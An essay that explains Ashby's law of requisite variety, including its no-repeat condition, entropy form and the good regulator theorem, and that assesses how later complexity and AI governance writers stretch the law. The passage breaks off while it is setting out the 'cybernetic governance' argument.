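# How AI ethics and governance writing uses Ashby's law of requisite variety

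## What Ashby's law says and what it assumes

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It is a theorem about how far a regulator with few responses can narrow the outcomes of many disturbances. Writers on AI ethics and governance cite or echo it in support of three broader slogans: only AI can regulate AI, nobody can control advanced AI, and regulation must be as complex as the AI it governs.

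In Ashby's law, a *regulator* is a person or thing that chooses responses to events to keep certain quantities, the *essential variables*, within acceptable limits. In one of Ashby's examples, an aircraft on autopilot, these are yaw, pitch and roll. Everything else about the flight, such as the angle of the ailerons, may vary freely. Gusts of wind, passengers walking down the aisle and uneven engine thrust are *disturbances*, and each would tilt the plane if the regulator didn't respond. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. Eight possible gusts have a variety of 8, or 3 bits. Variety doesn't measure how strong the gusts are, how intelligent the pilot is or how many parts the autopilot has.

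### The outcome table

To get at the limit, Ashby asks the reader to forget regulation for a while and watch a game. Two players, D and R, have a table in front of them that both can read. D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where row and column cross gives the outcome. Here is Ashby's first table, with X, Y and Z in place of the original letters for the outcomes:

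| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | Z |
| 2 | X | Z | Y |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |

If R wants X, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and wins every time. R could force Y or Z just as easily. Without column γ, R can still get X against moves 1 and 2, but can get only Y or Z against move 3. With only two columns, R cannot force the same outcome against every move in this table.

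Regulation has the same structure as this game. The rows are disturbances, the columns are the regulator's possible responses, and the outcomes are states of the essential variables, only some of which are acceptable. The table represents the world as the regulator finds it, giving the outcome of each response to each disturbance. Ashby insists that the theorem depends on nothing else. It holds whether the regulator, R, is a brain, a committee or a machine, and no new invention can overturn it, because it is a fact about how letters fit into rows and columns.

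### The bound and its proof

Little can be proved about tables in general, because their cells may contain anything. Ashby therefore considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so that under any one response, different disturbances always give different outcomes. The table above satisfies this no-repeat condition. Ashby excludes other tables because R need not change response every time D changes move, which makes R's game "too easy to be of interest". This is a mathematician's reason for excluding them, and a government or company with something to keep safe would welcome an easy table.

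Now let the table have r rows and c columns, and let R settle on one response for each row. Take any single outcome, say X. Under the no-repeat condition X occurs at most once in each column, so it occurs at most c times in the whole table, and R can use it to answer at most c of the rows. Two outcomes can deal with at most 2c rows, three with at most 3c. But R has to answer all r rows. So however well R plays, at least r/c different outcomes remain, rounded up to a whole number. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

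V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(O), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties, in bits, of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. Ashby proves the same thing by going through the table row by row. To get the first row's outcome again in the second row, R must move to a new column, and to another new one in the third. After c rows no unused column is left, so a second outcome must appear. Ashby summarizes this as "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", which is true of tables that satisfy the condition but false of many that do not.

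Suppose a dial has twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11 in a circle, and rests at 0. A disturbance pushes it forward by 0 to 11 notches, so there are twelve possible disturbances. The regulator has three responses: it can turn the dial back by 0, 4 or 8 notches. Under any one response, the twelve pushes leave the dial in twelve different places, so the no-repeat condition holds. The dial must therefore have at least 12/3 = 4 possible final positions, however the regulator chooses among its responses. The regulator can achieve this minimum by doing nothing after a push of 0 to 3 notches, turning the dial back 4 after a push of 4 to 7, and turning it back 8 after a push of 8 to 11. The dial then always ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3. In bits, subtracting the variety of the responses (1.58) from that of the disturbances (3.58) gives 2, which corresponds to four outcomes.

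A press photographer who photographs twenty subjects that differ in lighting and distance, and wants every image to have the same density and sharpness, needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law "intuitively obvious and hardly deserving statement" in small cases like this. He expected it to be useful in very large systems, where nobody can see the answer by inspection.

### When one response handles many disturbances

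One of Ashby's exercises shows what happens when the no-repeat condition fails. A butler expects a guest but does not know which of three it will be. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry will please either man and gin will please Mrs. B, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests. The condition fails because the outcome "guest content" appears twice in the column for sherry.

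The same proof works if an outcome may appear up to k times in any one column. Each outcome can then cover up to kc rows instead of c, so at least r/(kc) outcomes remain. Ashby gives this as an extension of the law, written in logarithms as V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R). (The printed formula mistakenly has "log V(R)", but V(R) is already a logarithm.) The term log k is the variety that the table blocks without any action by R.

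Few regulators have to hit one exact outcome, either. If a of the outcomes are acceptable, and each of those appears at most k times in a column, then the acceptable cells in c columns cover at most kac rows. To keep every outcome acceptable, R therefore needs at least r/(ka) responses. The *requisite variety* in the law's name is the smallest number of responses that is enough in practice, and it is never less than r/(ka). For the butler, r is 3, k is 2 and a is 1, so r/(ka) is 1.5, which means at least two drinks. For the dial, k is 1, and the regulator needs at least three responses if positions 0 to 3 are all acceptable, six if only 0 and 1 are, and twelve if only 0 is.

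At the far end of the scale, k equals r. A *uniform response* gives the same outcome whatever the disturbance, and if that outcome is acceptable, one response can be enough however many disturbances there are. Ashby described such defences a chapter before the law. The tortoise's shell reduces blows, bites and knocks to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, and tree bark, blubber and the human skull work in the same way. Ashby contrasts the shell with a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with its own parry, and says the rest of the book will deal with the fencer's kind of defence. The law is part of that discussion, and it constrains regulators that, like the fencer, must respond differently to different disturbances.

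Responding the same way to every situation has a drawback once there is more than one essential variable. Suppose an AI service can encounter any of twelve equally likely situations, nine harmless and three dangerous, and its operator can either leave it running or shut it down.

| Situation | Leave running | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (9 of 12) | safe, work done | safe, work lost |
| Dangerous (3 of 12) | harm | safe, no useful work lost |

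If safety is the only essential variable, all twelve entries in the right-hand column are the same outcome, "safe", and the operator needs only one response and no information. If usefulness is also essential, the column contains two outcomes, one of them unacceptable. The operator then needs both responses and has to tell the three dangerous situations from the nine harmless ones, which takes an average of 0.81 bits per situation. If doing the work well also requires a different action in each harmless situation, the operator needs ten responses, and the law applies at nearly full strength to the useful part of the job.

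So the no-repeat condition depends partly on the world and partly on what people decide to care about. Ashby allows for targets with several components. For example, a thermostat might have to keep the temperature between 36° and 37°C most of the time and also correct a ten-degree displacement within a minute. Each added component separates outcomes that previously counted as the same. Whether a given shutdown works, for instance whether someone can trigger it in time, affects what the table's cells contain, and the theorem takes those contents as given.

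### The law in bits of information

The counting form treats every disturbance alike, however rare. A second form uses entropy, the measure of average uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the disturbances have probabilities p, their entropy H(D) is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. Twelve equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3.58 bits. If one of the twelve turns up 89 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.88 bits, because an observer can usually guess what is coming. The other quantity needed is the mutual information I(D;R), the number of bits by which knowledge of R's response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance. The law then reads:

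H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

Learning R's response cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the outcome, so H(O) ≥ H(O|R), where the bar means "given". For any fixed response, the no-repeat condition pairs disturbances and outcomes one to one, so H(O|R) = H(D|R), which equals H(D) − I(D;R) by the definition of mutual information. If outcomes may repeat up to k times in a column, this lower bound on H(O) falls by log k. Ashby's own derivation gives H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) points out in a modern restatement that this is the same bound, since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance.

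The entropy form shows something a count of responses does not, that a large repertoire is useless unless the regulator's choice of response depends on the disturbance. If a regulator picks one of the three dial responses at random, its responses have 1.58 bits of variety but zero mutual information with the disturbance, and the outcomes are as uncertain as if nobody had acted. Ashby concludes that no regulator can do better than its capacity as a channel of communication, which is the most information it can carry in a given time.

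One exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with numbers. A general faces an army of ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers supply the general's intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about a seventeenth of the ten million needed for complete regulation. Better intelligence would not be enough, because the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. The calculation assumes that every distinguishable manoeuvre needs its own reply. A fortress wall would change the result because it can block many different manoeuvres.

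Ashby also noticed that Shannon had proved nearly the same thing about telephone lines. By Shannon's tenth theorem, the amount of noise that a second, correcting channel can remove from a message cannot exceed the information that channel carries. The theorem becomes the law of requisite variety if the noise is the disturbance, the correcting channel is the regulator, and the message is constancy. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted in a 1991 collection), Ashby recalls that he found the connection only after the law, and that he came to it from biology. In these terms, good regulation stops information about disturbances from reaching the essential variables. This is why, in the book, the better of two thermostatic water baths is the one whose temperature record contains no information about the day's draughts and cold flasks.

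Physicists later proved a bound of the same shape. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blind with one that first measures the state of the system. Blind, or open-loop, control can reduce the system's entropy by some amount ΔH(open). With measurement the reduction obeys

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where X is the state of the system and C the state of the controller. Each bit of information gathered therefore yields at most one bit of extra control. Their smallest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Flipping blind achieves nothing. A controller that knows the state can always bring it to 0, and so turns one bit of knowledge into one bit of order. With a faulty sensor the gain shrinks: if the two states are equally likely and the sensor errs 11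 per cent of the time, half a bit of uncertainty remains.

The ΔH(open) term accounts for uniform responses. In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd remark that an action which sends both states to 0 needs no information. They also specify that ΔH(open) must be the largest reduction in uncertainty possible without measurement, taken over every possible starting distribution, because measurement changes the distribution on which the controller then acts. Ashby's log k and their ΔH(open) both represent the amount of control that needs no knowledge of what has happened. This amount can also be negative. Where every available action amplifies small errors, as in some chaotic systems, a controller has to gather a certain number of bits at each step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

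Entropy is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. A system that ends in catastrophe one time in a hundred and in the same safe state otherwise has an outcome entropy of 0.08 bits, which looks like excellent regulation. Shannon's entropy also suits long runs of independent repetitions. For events that happen once, Girolami and colleagues recommend returning to Ashby's original counting form or using other measures of information. The table is therefore more suitable than entropy for assessing a claim about a single irreversible failure.

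### The good regulator theorem

The law is often cited with a later theorem, usually summarised as the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, prove something narrower. They take as given the table of outcomes and a fixed probability for each state of the system, and they define success as minimising the entropy of the outcomes. Under those assumptions, the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so its responses are a function of the system's states. The proof shows that a best regulator may randomise only among responses that lead to the same outcome. If two responses to one state led to different outcomes, shifting probability from one to the other would make the outcomes more predictable. The remaining randomness does not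 improve regulation, so the simplest regulator has none. "Model" here means only that function. Conant and Ashby grant that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but these are needlessly complex. If giving the same response to every state works as well as any alternative, the function can be a constant, and a regulator that always takes the same action then counts as a model.

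### What the theorem does not cover

Opinions differ on how significant the law is. A notebook page on Ashby, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem of information theory with truly profound consequences. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook options when they design controllers. Ashby had already accepted the first point, writing in the book that the law "owes nothing to experiment". Dewhurst's warning is more useful, because a designer who has learned "only variety can destroy variety" without the no-repeat condition may never look for the shell.

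Requisite variety is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a second regulator of the dial has three responses, which turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 notches. This regulator can also hold the dial to four outcomes, but they are 0, 3, 6 and 9, spread around the circle. If the acceptable positions are 0 to 3, it fails against every push of six notches or more, which is half of all the disturbances, whereas the first regulator never fails. The two have the same variety, but only the first has the responses needed to keep the dial in the acceptable positions. Outcomes can also be perfectly predictable and still bad, as with a plane that always crashes. Touchette and Lloyd accordingly describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control and not the whole of it, and Girolami and colleagues observe that low entropy does not reveal which state a system has settled into.

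The law also has nothing to do with who chooses well. In chess each side has 20 legal first moves, and the better player still wins. Ashby discusses chess as an outcome table in which each row or column is a player's play through the whole game rather than a single move, and notes that this is the pay-off matrix of game theory. The outcomes for a player are then win, draw and loss. Because there are so many ways to play and only three outcomes, outcomes repeat enormously often in every column, and the bound excludes nothing of interest. The game depends on finding a good column, and the theorem assumes that R knows the table and has the skill to read it.

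Several other assumptions favour the regulator in the same way, including that R sees the disturbance exactly and finishes responding before it takes effect. Real regulators often do neither. A thermostat responds to a cold flask only when the water has begun to cool, and Ashby shows that a regulator of this type can never hold its variable perfectly constant, because perfect success would cut off its own supply of information. It can still do well, since small errors give warning of large ones. Poor information, slowness or lack of skill can only make a regulator do worse than the bound. These are good grounds for pessimism about particular regulators, but a writer who relies on them needs evidence of those failings as well as the law. If the no-repeat condition fails, however, a regulator may do far better than r/c suggests.

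The number of disturbances, r, is easy to overestimate. Ashby warns that the variety of a system's disturbances makes it hard to regulate, not its size, although larger systems tend to produce more varied disturbances. If the disturbances turn out to be linked, so that some combinations never occur, their true variety is smaller than it looked, and a regulator may be able to handle a task that seemed impossible. Ashby calls finding such a constraint the regulator's only hope when it cannot grow and nothing else has worked. A rule that prevents certain disturbances from arising has a similar effect, since it removes their rows from the table before the regulator has to respond.

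The variety of disturbances and the variety of responses must also be counted over the same period. Suppose a water bath meets one of three disturbances each minute: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of disturbances, a number with 191 digits, and full regulation needs just as many possible sequences of responses. A device with three responses can produce that many by using one of the three each minute. Regulation looks hopeless if the 191-digit number is compared with the device's three responses, but that compares sequences over 400 minutes with the options available in one minute.

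Finally, the law limits how much a regulator can control directly, but a regulator can control more by building or choosing another one. Ashby applied the law to dictatorship, writing that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. Yet the last chapters of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explain how a small regulator can bring a larger one into existence. Someone whose equipment suffers hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second cannot counter them by hand. Choosing a mains stabiliser from a catalogue of three items takes only 1.58 bits, and the stabiliser then counters the fluctuations. Ashby compares this with a crane, whose driver supplies almost none of the energy that lifts the load. The law still holds because the extra capacity has to come from somewhere, in this case the manufacturer.

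Ashby assumes throughout that somebody has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. One can use the law to show that a set of responses is too small for a goal, but not to choose the goal.

### Four questions and three verdicts

Anyone who meets the law in an argument about AI can test the argument with four questions.

1. What are D, R and the essential variables? "Society must regulate AI" supplies none of the three in usable form. "The hospital's pharmacists must catch every dosing error the software makes before it reaches a patient" supplies them all.
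2. Does the no-repeat condition hold? If one response gives the same acceptable outcome against many disturbances, the regulator may need far fewer responses than there are disturbances.
3. What goes into the count? It should be distinguishable disturbances and distinguishable responses, over the same stretch of time. Parameters, lines of code, pages of legislation and points of IQ are counts of something else.
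4. Is a necessary condition standing in for a sufficient one? Too little variety can rule out success. Enough variety does not bring it about, and more variety than an opponent does not decide who wins.

The answers place each claim in one of three groups. A claim *follows* from the law if it meets the law's assumptions, including the no-repeat condition or its relaxed form with a stated k. It rests on *analogy* if it applies the idea of matching responses to disturbances in a setting where nobody has shown that the assumptions hold. It is a *conflation* if it uses "variety" to mean intelligence, power or complexity. Claims in the last two groups may still be true, but they need support other than the law.

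## How the law became a rule about complexity

Ashby's inequality compares a regulator's responses with the disturbances it has to respond to. Many later writers instead compare the whole regulator with the whole system it regulates. Umpleby's dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Law of Requisite Variety*, requires the regulator's variety to equal or exceed "the variety in the system being regulated", a wording that leaves out disturbances. In Ashby's example, an autopilot responds to gusts of wind, which are not part of the aircraft, and most of what happens inside the aircraft has no effect on yaw, pitch or roll.

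Writers on complex systems and AI have made further substitutions. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, replaces variety with complexity. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, compare outputs with inputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose a science of AI agents called Agent Cybernetics, and one of its theorems compares two state spaces. Side by side, the conditions for complete regulation look like this:

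| Source | What the regulator needs enough of | What it has to equal or exceed |
|---|---|---|
| *An Introduction to Cybernetics* | responses | disturbances, if no outcome repeats in a column and only one is acceptable |
| Principia Cybernetica Web (Umpleby) | variety in the regulator | variety in the regulated system |
| Gershenson | complexity of the controller | complexity of the controlled system |
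| Cody and colleagues | variety of the regulator's outputs | variety of the regulated system's inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | distinguishable states of the regulator | distinguishable states of its environment |

Even a wording that keeps the disturbances can be too strong. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web companion to Umpleby's entry, Heylighen and Joslyn discuss the common claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the perturbations it faces. They write that it "does not hold in general". The claim leaves out buffering, which absorbs some of the variety before the controller has to act. Their example is a bacterium with two actions, moving at random more often or less often, that still finds food and avoids poisons in complicated surroundings. Buffering probably doesn't fully explain its success. The bacterium chooses repeatedly, so its variety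 over an hour is much greater than two, and it can succeed in any place with food and no poison.

### Complexity in place of variety

Gershenson begins with an example that fits Ashby's law well. An industrial robot that installs four types of screw has to tell four situations apart and act differently in each. If the factory adds two more types, the robot has to handle six. Each type needs its own response because a wrong action spoils the job.

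Gershenson credits Yaneer Bar-Yam with noticing that variety can be a synonym of complexity, and derives a much broader rule, the "law of requisite complexity", which says that an efficient active controller needs at least the complexity of what it controls. The phrase has caught on, and Crutchfield's commentary on Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is titled *Requisite Complexity*. Bar-Yam's own summary of Ashby's law, in *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004), is more careful. It relates a system's control states to the variations in control that an effective response requires. The law of requisite complexity drops the restriction to what an effective response requires, and with it both the no-repeat condition and the essential variables.

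It also replaces variety with complexity, which Gershenson defines as the product of two numbers between zero and one. *Emergence* is Shannon's information, scaled so that a completely unpredictable system scores one. *Self-organization*, its opposite, can be taken as one minus emergence. Complexity is therefore low for both perfectly ordered and perfectly random systems, and highest in between.

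This measure gives odd results for the dial with twelve possible pushes. If all twelve are equally likely, emergence is one, self-organization is zero and the complexity of the disturbances is zero. A jammed controller that always makes the same move also has zero complexity, so it satisfies the law of requisite complexity, but by Ashby's law it leaves the dial with all twelve final positions. If one push instead occurs 89 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each, emergence falls to about 0.25 and complexity rises to about 0.19, while the information needed for complete regulation falls from 3.58 bits to 0.88. The easier task is more complex by Gershenson's measure, so a rule based on that measure cannot be a generalization of Ashby's law and is a conflation in the terms used for sorting claims about AI.

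The rule might still be a useful generalization from experience, and Gershenson has some evidence for it. Gershenson and colleagues simulated traffic lights that adjust to passing cars, and found that they performed close to the theoretical optimum at every traffic density. The lights were more complex than the traffic at almost all densities, and performance was furthest from the optimum at the densities where they were less complex. This is a correlation in one kind of system, and establishing a rule for controllers in general would take many more such cases. Gershenson also concludes that systems will be viable if their complexity exceeds that of their environment, which treats greater complexity as sufficient, whereas Ashby's condition was only necessary.

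### Outputs, inputs and states

Cody and colleagues stay much closer to Ashby. They are systems engineers who doubt that an AI system can be built like a bridge, from parts with fixed jobs. An AI system's outputs change its surroundings, which in turn change its later inputs. In their model, the environment receives inputs from the regulator and from elsewhere, and each combination leads to an outcome. The inputs from elsewhere are Ashby's disturbances, and the outcomes are still separate from everything else the environment does.

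The no-repeat condition is missing, however, and the inequality has become an equation. In Ashby's letters, they write

min V(O) = max{V(D) − V(R), 0}

The formula V(D) − V(R) can overestimate or underestimate the minimum variety of outcomes. If a shell turns twelve kinds of blow into the same harmless outcome, the formula gives a minimum of 3.58 bits, but the actual minimum is zero. If two disturbances and two responses produce four different outcomes, the formula gives zero, but the regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than two, or one bit. Ashby is partly responsible for the underestimate. After proving that the variety of outcomes cannot be less than V(D) − V(R), he wrote in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that this difference is the minimum, as if a regulator could always reach it.

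Cody and colleagues divide a system into a *core*, the elements that are the same at two different times, and a *periphery*, the elements that have changed. In a neural network, the functions that pass information between layers belong to the core, and the parameter values and training data belong to the periphery. They deduce that if a stable regulator's core has less variety than its environment's core, the regulator must be using its periphery to make up the difference. This would be useful for an engineer to know, because it would mean that the system depends on parts that keep changing. But because of the missing condition, the deduction fails whenever one unchanging output can deal with several of the environment's inputs.

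Wang and colleagues write about AI agents, language models that work through long tasks by taking actions, reading the results and deciding what to do next. They define variety, V, as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, and present as a theorem that a regulator R can completely control an environment E only if V(R) ≥ V(E). From this they conclude that "capability is ultimately a function of state-space coverage", and not only of computing power. Their design principle for agents requires both the agent's possible outputs and its internal states to have at least as much variety as the environment. The theorem keeps none of the law's restrictions. It omits the no-repeat condition and the essential variables, and treats every state of the environment as though it were a disturbance.

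A cabinet of electrical relays is a counterexample. Suppose it holds 1,000 relays, each either on or off, so that it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ internal states, a variety of 1,000 bits. The only essential variable is the temperature, which has to stay between 20°C and 30°C. With every relay off, the cabinet settles at 20°C, and each relay that is on adds 0.03 degrees. A fan has three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 10 or 20 degrees. The regulator leaves the fan off when up to 333 relays are on, uses the middle setting for 334 to 666, and uses the top setting for 667 to 1,000. This always keeps the temperature in range with only three responses, a variety of 1.58 bits.

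Ashby's law holds here too. The number of relays that are on can take 1,001 values, and any one fan setting keeps the temperature acceptable for at most 334 of them. Three is therefore the smallest number of settings that works. The theorem about state spaces would require a regulator with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to do the same job.

If the goal were instead to return every relay to a prescribed position after a random disturbance, each pattern would need its own correction, and the operator would need all 1,000 bits. Ashby also includes a machine's starting state among the disturbances, D, when the outcome depends on it and nobody can set it in advance. The starting state then counts only so far as it affects the outcome. Under the cabinet's original goal, the patterns fall into three groups that need different treatment.

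Wang and colleagues advise engineers to have an agent work in a compressed space containing what is relevant to its task, and use its full variety only when that proves insufficient. This advice fits the cabinet better than it fits their theorem. If control required a separate state for every state of the environment, compression would always reduce control. It can work because most differences between a computer's states don't matter to the task. Their distinction between outputs and internal states is also sound, because an agent with a hundred tools cannot choose the right one if it cannot tell apart two situations that require different tools.

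### Variety at the wrong scale

Other writers accept the word "complexity" but object to measuring it with a single number. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, use "variety" and "complexity" interchangeably and argue that counting behaviours is not enough when threats come in very different sizes. A robot that catches baseballs can ignore the vibrations of the ball's atoms, but a human body has to avoid threats as large as cars and as small as microbes. The muscles deal with cars and the immune system with microbes, and neither can do the other's work, however many behaviours it has.

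*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014) defines *scale* as the number of components that take part in a behaviour. Ten muscle fibres that each contract or relax independently have 1,024 possible combinations, but they rarely all contract at once. If they always act together, they have only two combinations but can move something heavy. Coordination gives a system more variety at large scales and less at small ones. The paper also points out that, by the usual measures of information, a gas of independent molecules is more complex than almost anything else. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a regulator to match the complexity of what it regulates but doesn't specify the scale.

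Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, made this into a theorem. They pair each component of a system with a part of the environment, made up of the conditions to which that component has to respond differently. The system *matches* its environment if the state of each component is enough to identify the state of the part paired with it. Complexity at scale 1 is the total information in the system. For each further scale, they cut one part of the system in two, and the complexity at that scale is the information the two pieces share. Under their multi-scale law, a system that matches its environment is at least as complex as the environment at every scale, provided that both are cut up in the same way.

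The smallest case has two components, each with two equally likely states:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The two vary independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The two always vary together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The 2025 journal version gives the example of two people moving a couch. At each moment, both must lift or both must rest, so the environment is in the bottom row. If the two people cannot cooperate, they act independently and are in the top row. They pass the single count, with 2 bits of variety to the environment's 1, but they fail to move the couch because at scale 2 they have 0 bits and the environment has 1. The opposite failure occurs when one central switch heats two rooms that get cold independently, because at scale 1 the switch has 1 bit and the rooms have 2.

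The proof relies on the fact that if each half of the system contains a complete record of its half of the environment, anything the two halves of the environment share must also appear in both halves of the system. The figures in each row add up to 2 bits for a related reason. As long as the components keep the same individual behaviour, any complexity gained at one scale must be lost at another. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate this with an organization of seven people who each have three units of complexity. If everybody copies the leader, the organization has three units at every scale from one to seven. If subordinates make some decisions themselves, it has more complexity at small scales and less at large ones, but the total is still 21.

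They conclude that government can be too centralized or too local for the problem it handles. A central government that sets all education policy cannot serve towns with different educational needs, and cities that each make their own rules cannot effectively regulate a corporation that operates in all of them. Deciding whether a particular country's towns need different policies requires knowledge of its schools.

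"At least as much complexity as the environment at every scale" is no stricter than the wordings in the earlier table, though it sounds stricter, because Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the environment as only those states that need different responses. Two states that can share a response count as one. This definition restores a limit that the other wordings had lost, but it can be hard to apply. Suppose the cellar of Ashby's butler also held brandy. Mr. C could then share sherry with Mr. A or brandy with Mrs. B, but Mr. A and Mrs. B would still need different drinks. The butler could not just merge guests in pairs. He would have to look at the whole list of guests and drinks to find that two drinks are enough.

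The multi-scale law also describes only what a system does, not its chain of command. Two unconnected thermostats will switch on together if their rooms get cold together, so they have complexity at scale 2 without anyone coordinating them. This weakens some practical conclusions people draw from multi-scale arguments. Norman and Bar-Yam recommend that special operations forces have local autonomy, like the cells of an immune system, and Bar-Yam concludes in an earlier paper that central control is inadequate for many problems in health care, education and the military. They may be right, but supporting these conclusions requires evidence that local conditions call for different responses and that central command cannot supply them, which an analogy with the immune system does not provide.

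### Counting a society

A more basic objection is that nobody can count the possible states of a large institution. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, writes for designers of business systems and considers most applications of the law to institutions and nations "more art than science". A citizen described only as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist has four possible states, but a large business may keep track of thousands of variables, and Berrisford calls its variety "incalculable, and well-nigh infinite".

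The main difficulty in measuring a society's variety is deciding which variables to include, not the size of the result. A million such citizens, varying independently, have 4¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, but that is only two million bits. Berrisford's smaller examples are more persuasive on the choice of variables. A thermometer has more marks in Fahrenheit than in Celsius, but a thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off distinguishes two conditions, too cold and warm enough. One person managing a lake may care about its water level and another about its fish, so they will give the same lake different varieties. A government that only wants to write to rich communists needs to know whether each citizen is one, which is two states instead of four. Variety therefore depends on what a regulator is trying to do, and "the variety of society" has no definite value until someone names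 the variables.

Berrisford also rejects advice that often accompanies the law. Heylighen and Joslyn recommend maximizing a system's internal variety, on the grounds that the perturbations it might meet are unlimited. Berrisford replies that the law does not imply this, and prefers a "lean controller" that knows only as much as it needs to, because collecting unused data is wasteful and the data are often poor. The better choice depends on how well people can foresee the disturbances. Spare responses are a sensible precaution against surprises, but only if they can change a relevant outcome.

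It also matters to Berrisford that societies, unlike thermostats, usually have several controllers acting on the same thing. Parents and teachers both regulate a child, sometimes with different aims. Ashby's table can represent this by counting the other controllers' actions as disturbances. But D then includes the actions of people who may change their behaviour in response to R, so a list of disturbances fixed before R acts no longer describes the problem.

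### When a tautology is useful

Dewhurst calls both the original law and its descendants tautologies, and complains that people who take the law for an empirical truth ignore "a wide class of contradictory phenomena". Shells and bacteria plausibly belong to that class, though they contradict only the slogan about variety destroying variety, not the theorem with its conditions included. Dewhurst accepts requisite variety as one strategy among others, suitable for certain control problems.

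Ashby compared the law, which he never based on experiment, to the fact that four objects can be arranged in a square and three cannot. Such a fact can still be useful, for example to someone working out how many posts they need to mark the corners of a square field.

A hospital ward has four beds and a single lamp at the nurses' station, which is either on or off. The designer wants the lamp to show a nurse which patient, if any, needs help. That makes five possible situations, including the one in which nobody needs help, but the lamp has only two states. Without another source of information, better wiring won't make the design work, and the designer can know this before buying anything. But if a nurse has time to check all four beds whenever the lamp comes on, the lamp is enough, because the same response covers four of the situations.

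So the tautology can show that a design is impossible when someone has established three facts independently of the law: which disturbances occur, which responses are available, and how many disturbances one response can acceptably handle. An error in any of these can make the conclusion false. If "disturbance" just means "whatever needs a separate response", the law means only that a regulator needs as many responses as it needs. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's formulation comes close to this, and it is informative only where there are other grounds for thinking that two conditions need different treatment. Given those grounds, a shortfall at any scale rules out a match, whatever the mechanism, though a surplus at every scale does not establish one.

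Ashby also uses the law in reverse, to learn about disturbances from a regulator that works. In one exercise, the crew on a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds at most once every five seconds and can set the rudder to one of fifty positions every second. Together these orders carry about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that these controls are normally enough to steer a ship safely, so Ashby asks the reader to infer an upper limit on the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it. The limit covers only disturbances that need separate orders. The sea's surface varies by far more than 6.3 bits a second, but the hull handles most of that without orders from the bridge.

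## Must regulation be as complex as the AI it governs?

People who start from the variety of AI have drawn opposite conclusions about regulating it. Advocates of "cybernetic governance" use Ashby's law to call for richer and more adaptive regulation. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, think generative AI is too varied for anyone to regulate effectively in advance, and they advise governments not to hurry.

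### Two arguments from variety

Cybernetic governance is a proposal to combine governance theory with cybernetics, the study of control and communication. Its main example is a soldier with a motorised exoskeleton, edited genes and a brain interface, all of which depend on digital systems and increasingly on AI. The laws of war, human rights law, data protection law, AI regulation and codes on medical experiments could all apply to this soldier at once, and different bodies enforce them. The argument cites Ashby's law by name, and its steps are roughly these:

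1. Technologies that used to be separate now meet on one platform, such as a soldier's body.
2. Each technology brings its own laws, ethical codes and regulators, which then overlap and conflict.
3. By Ashby's law, a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates.
4. A regulator's variety is the number of different rules or mechanisms it uses.
5. Governments should therefore add rules or mechanisms, limit the complexity of the technology, or regulate at a higher level through general principles.

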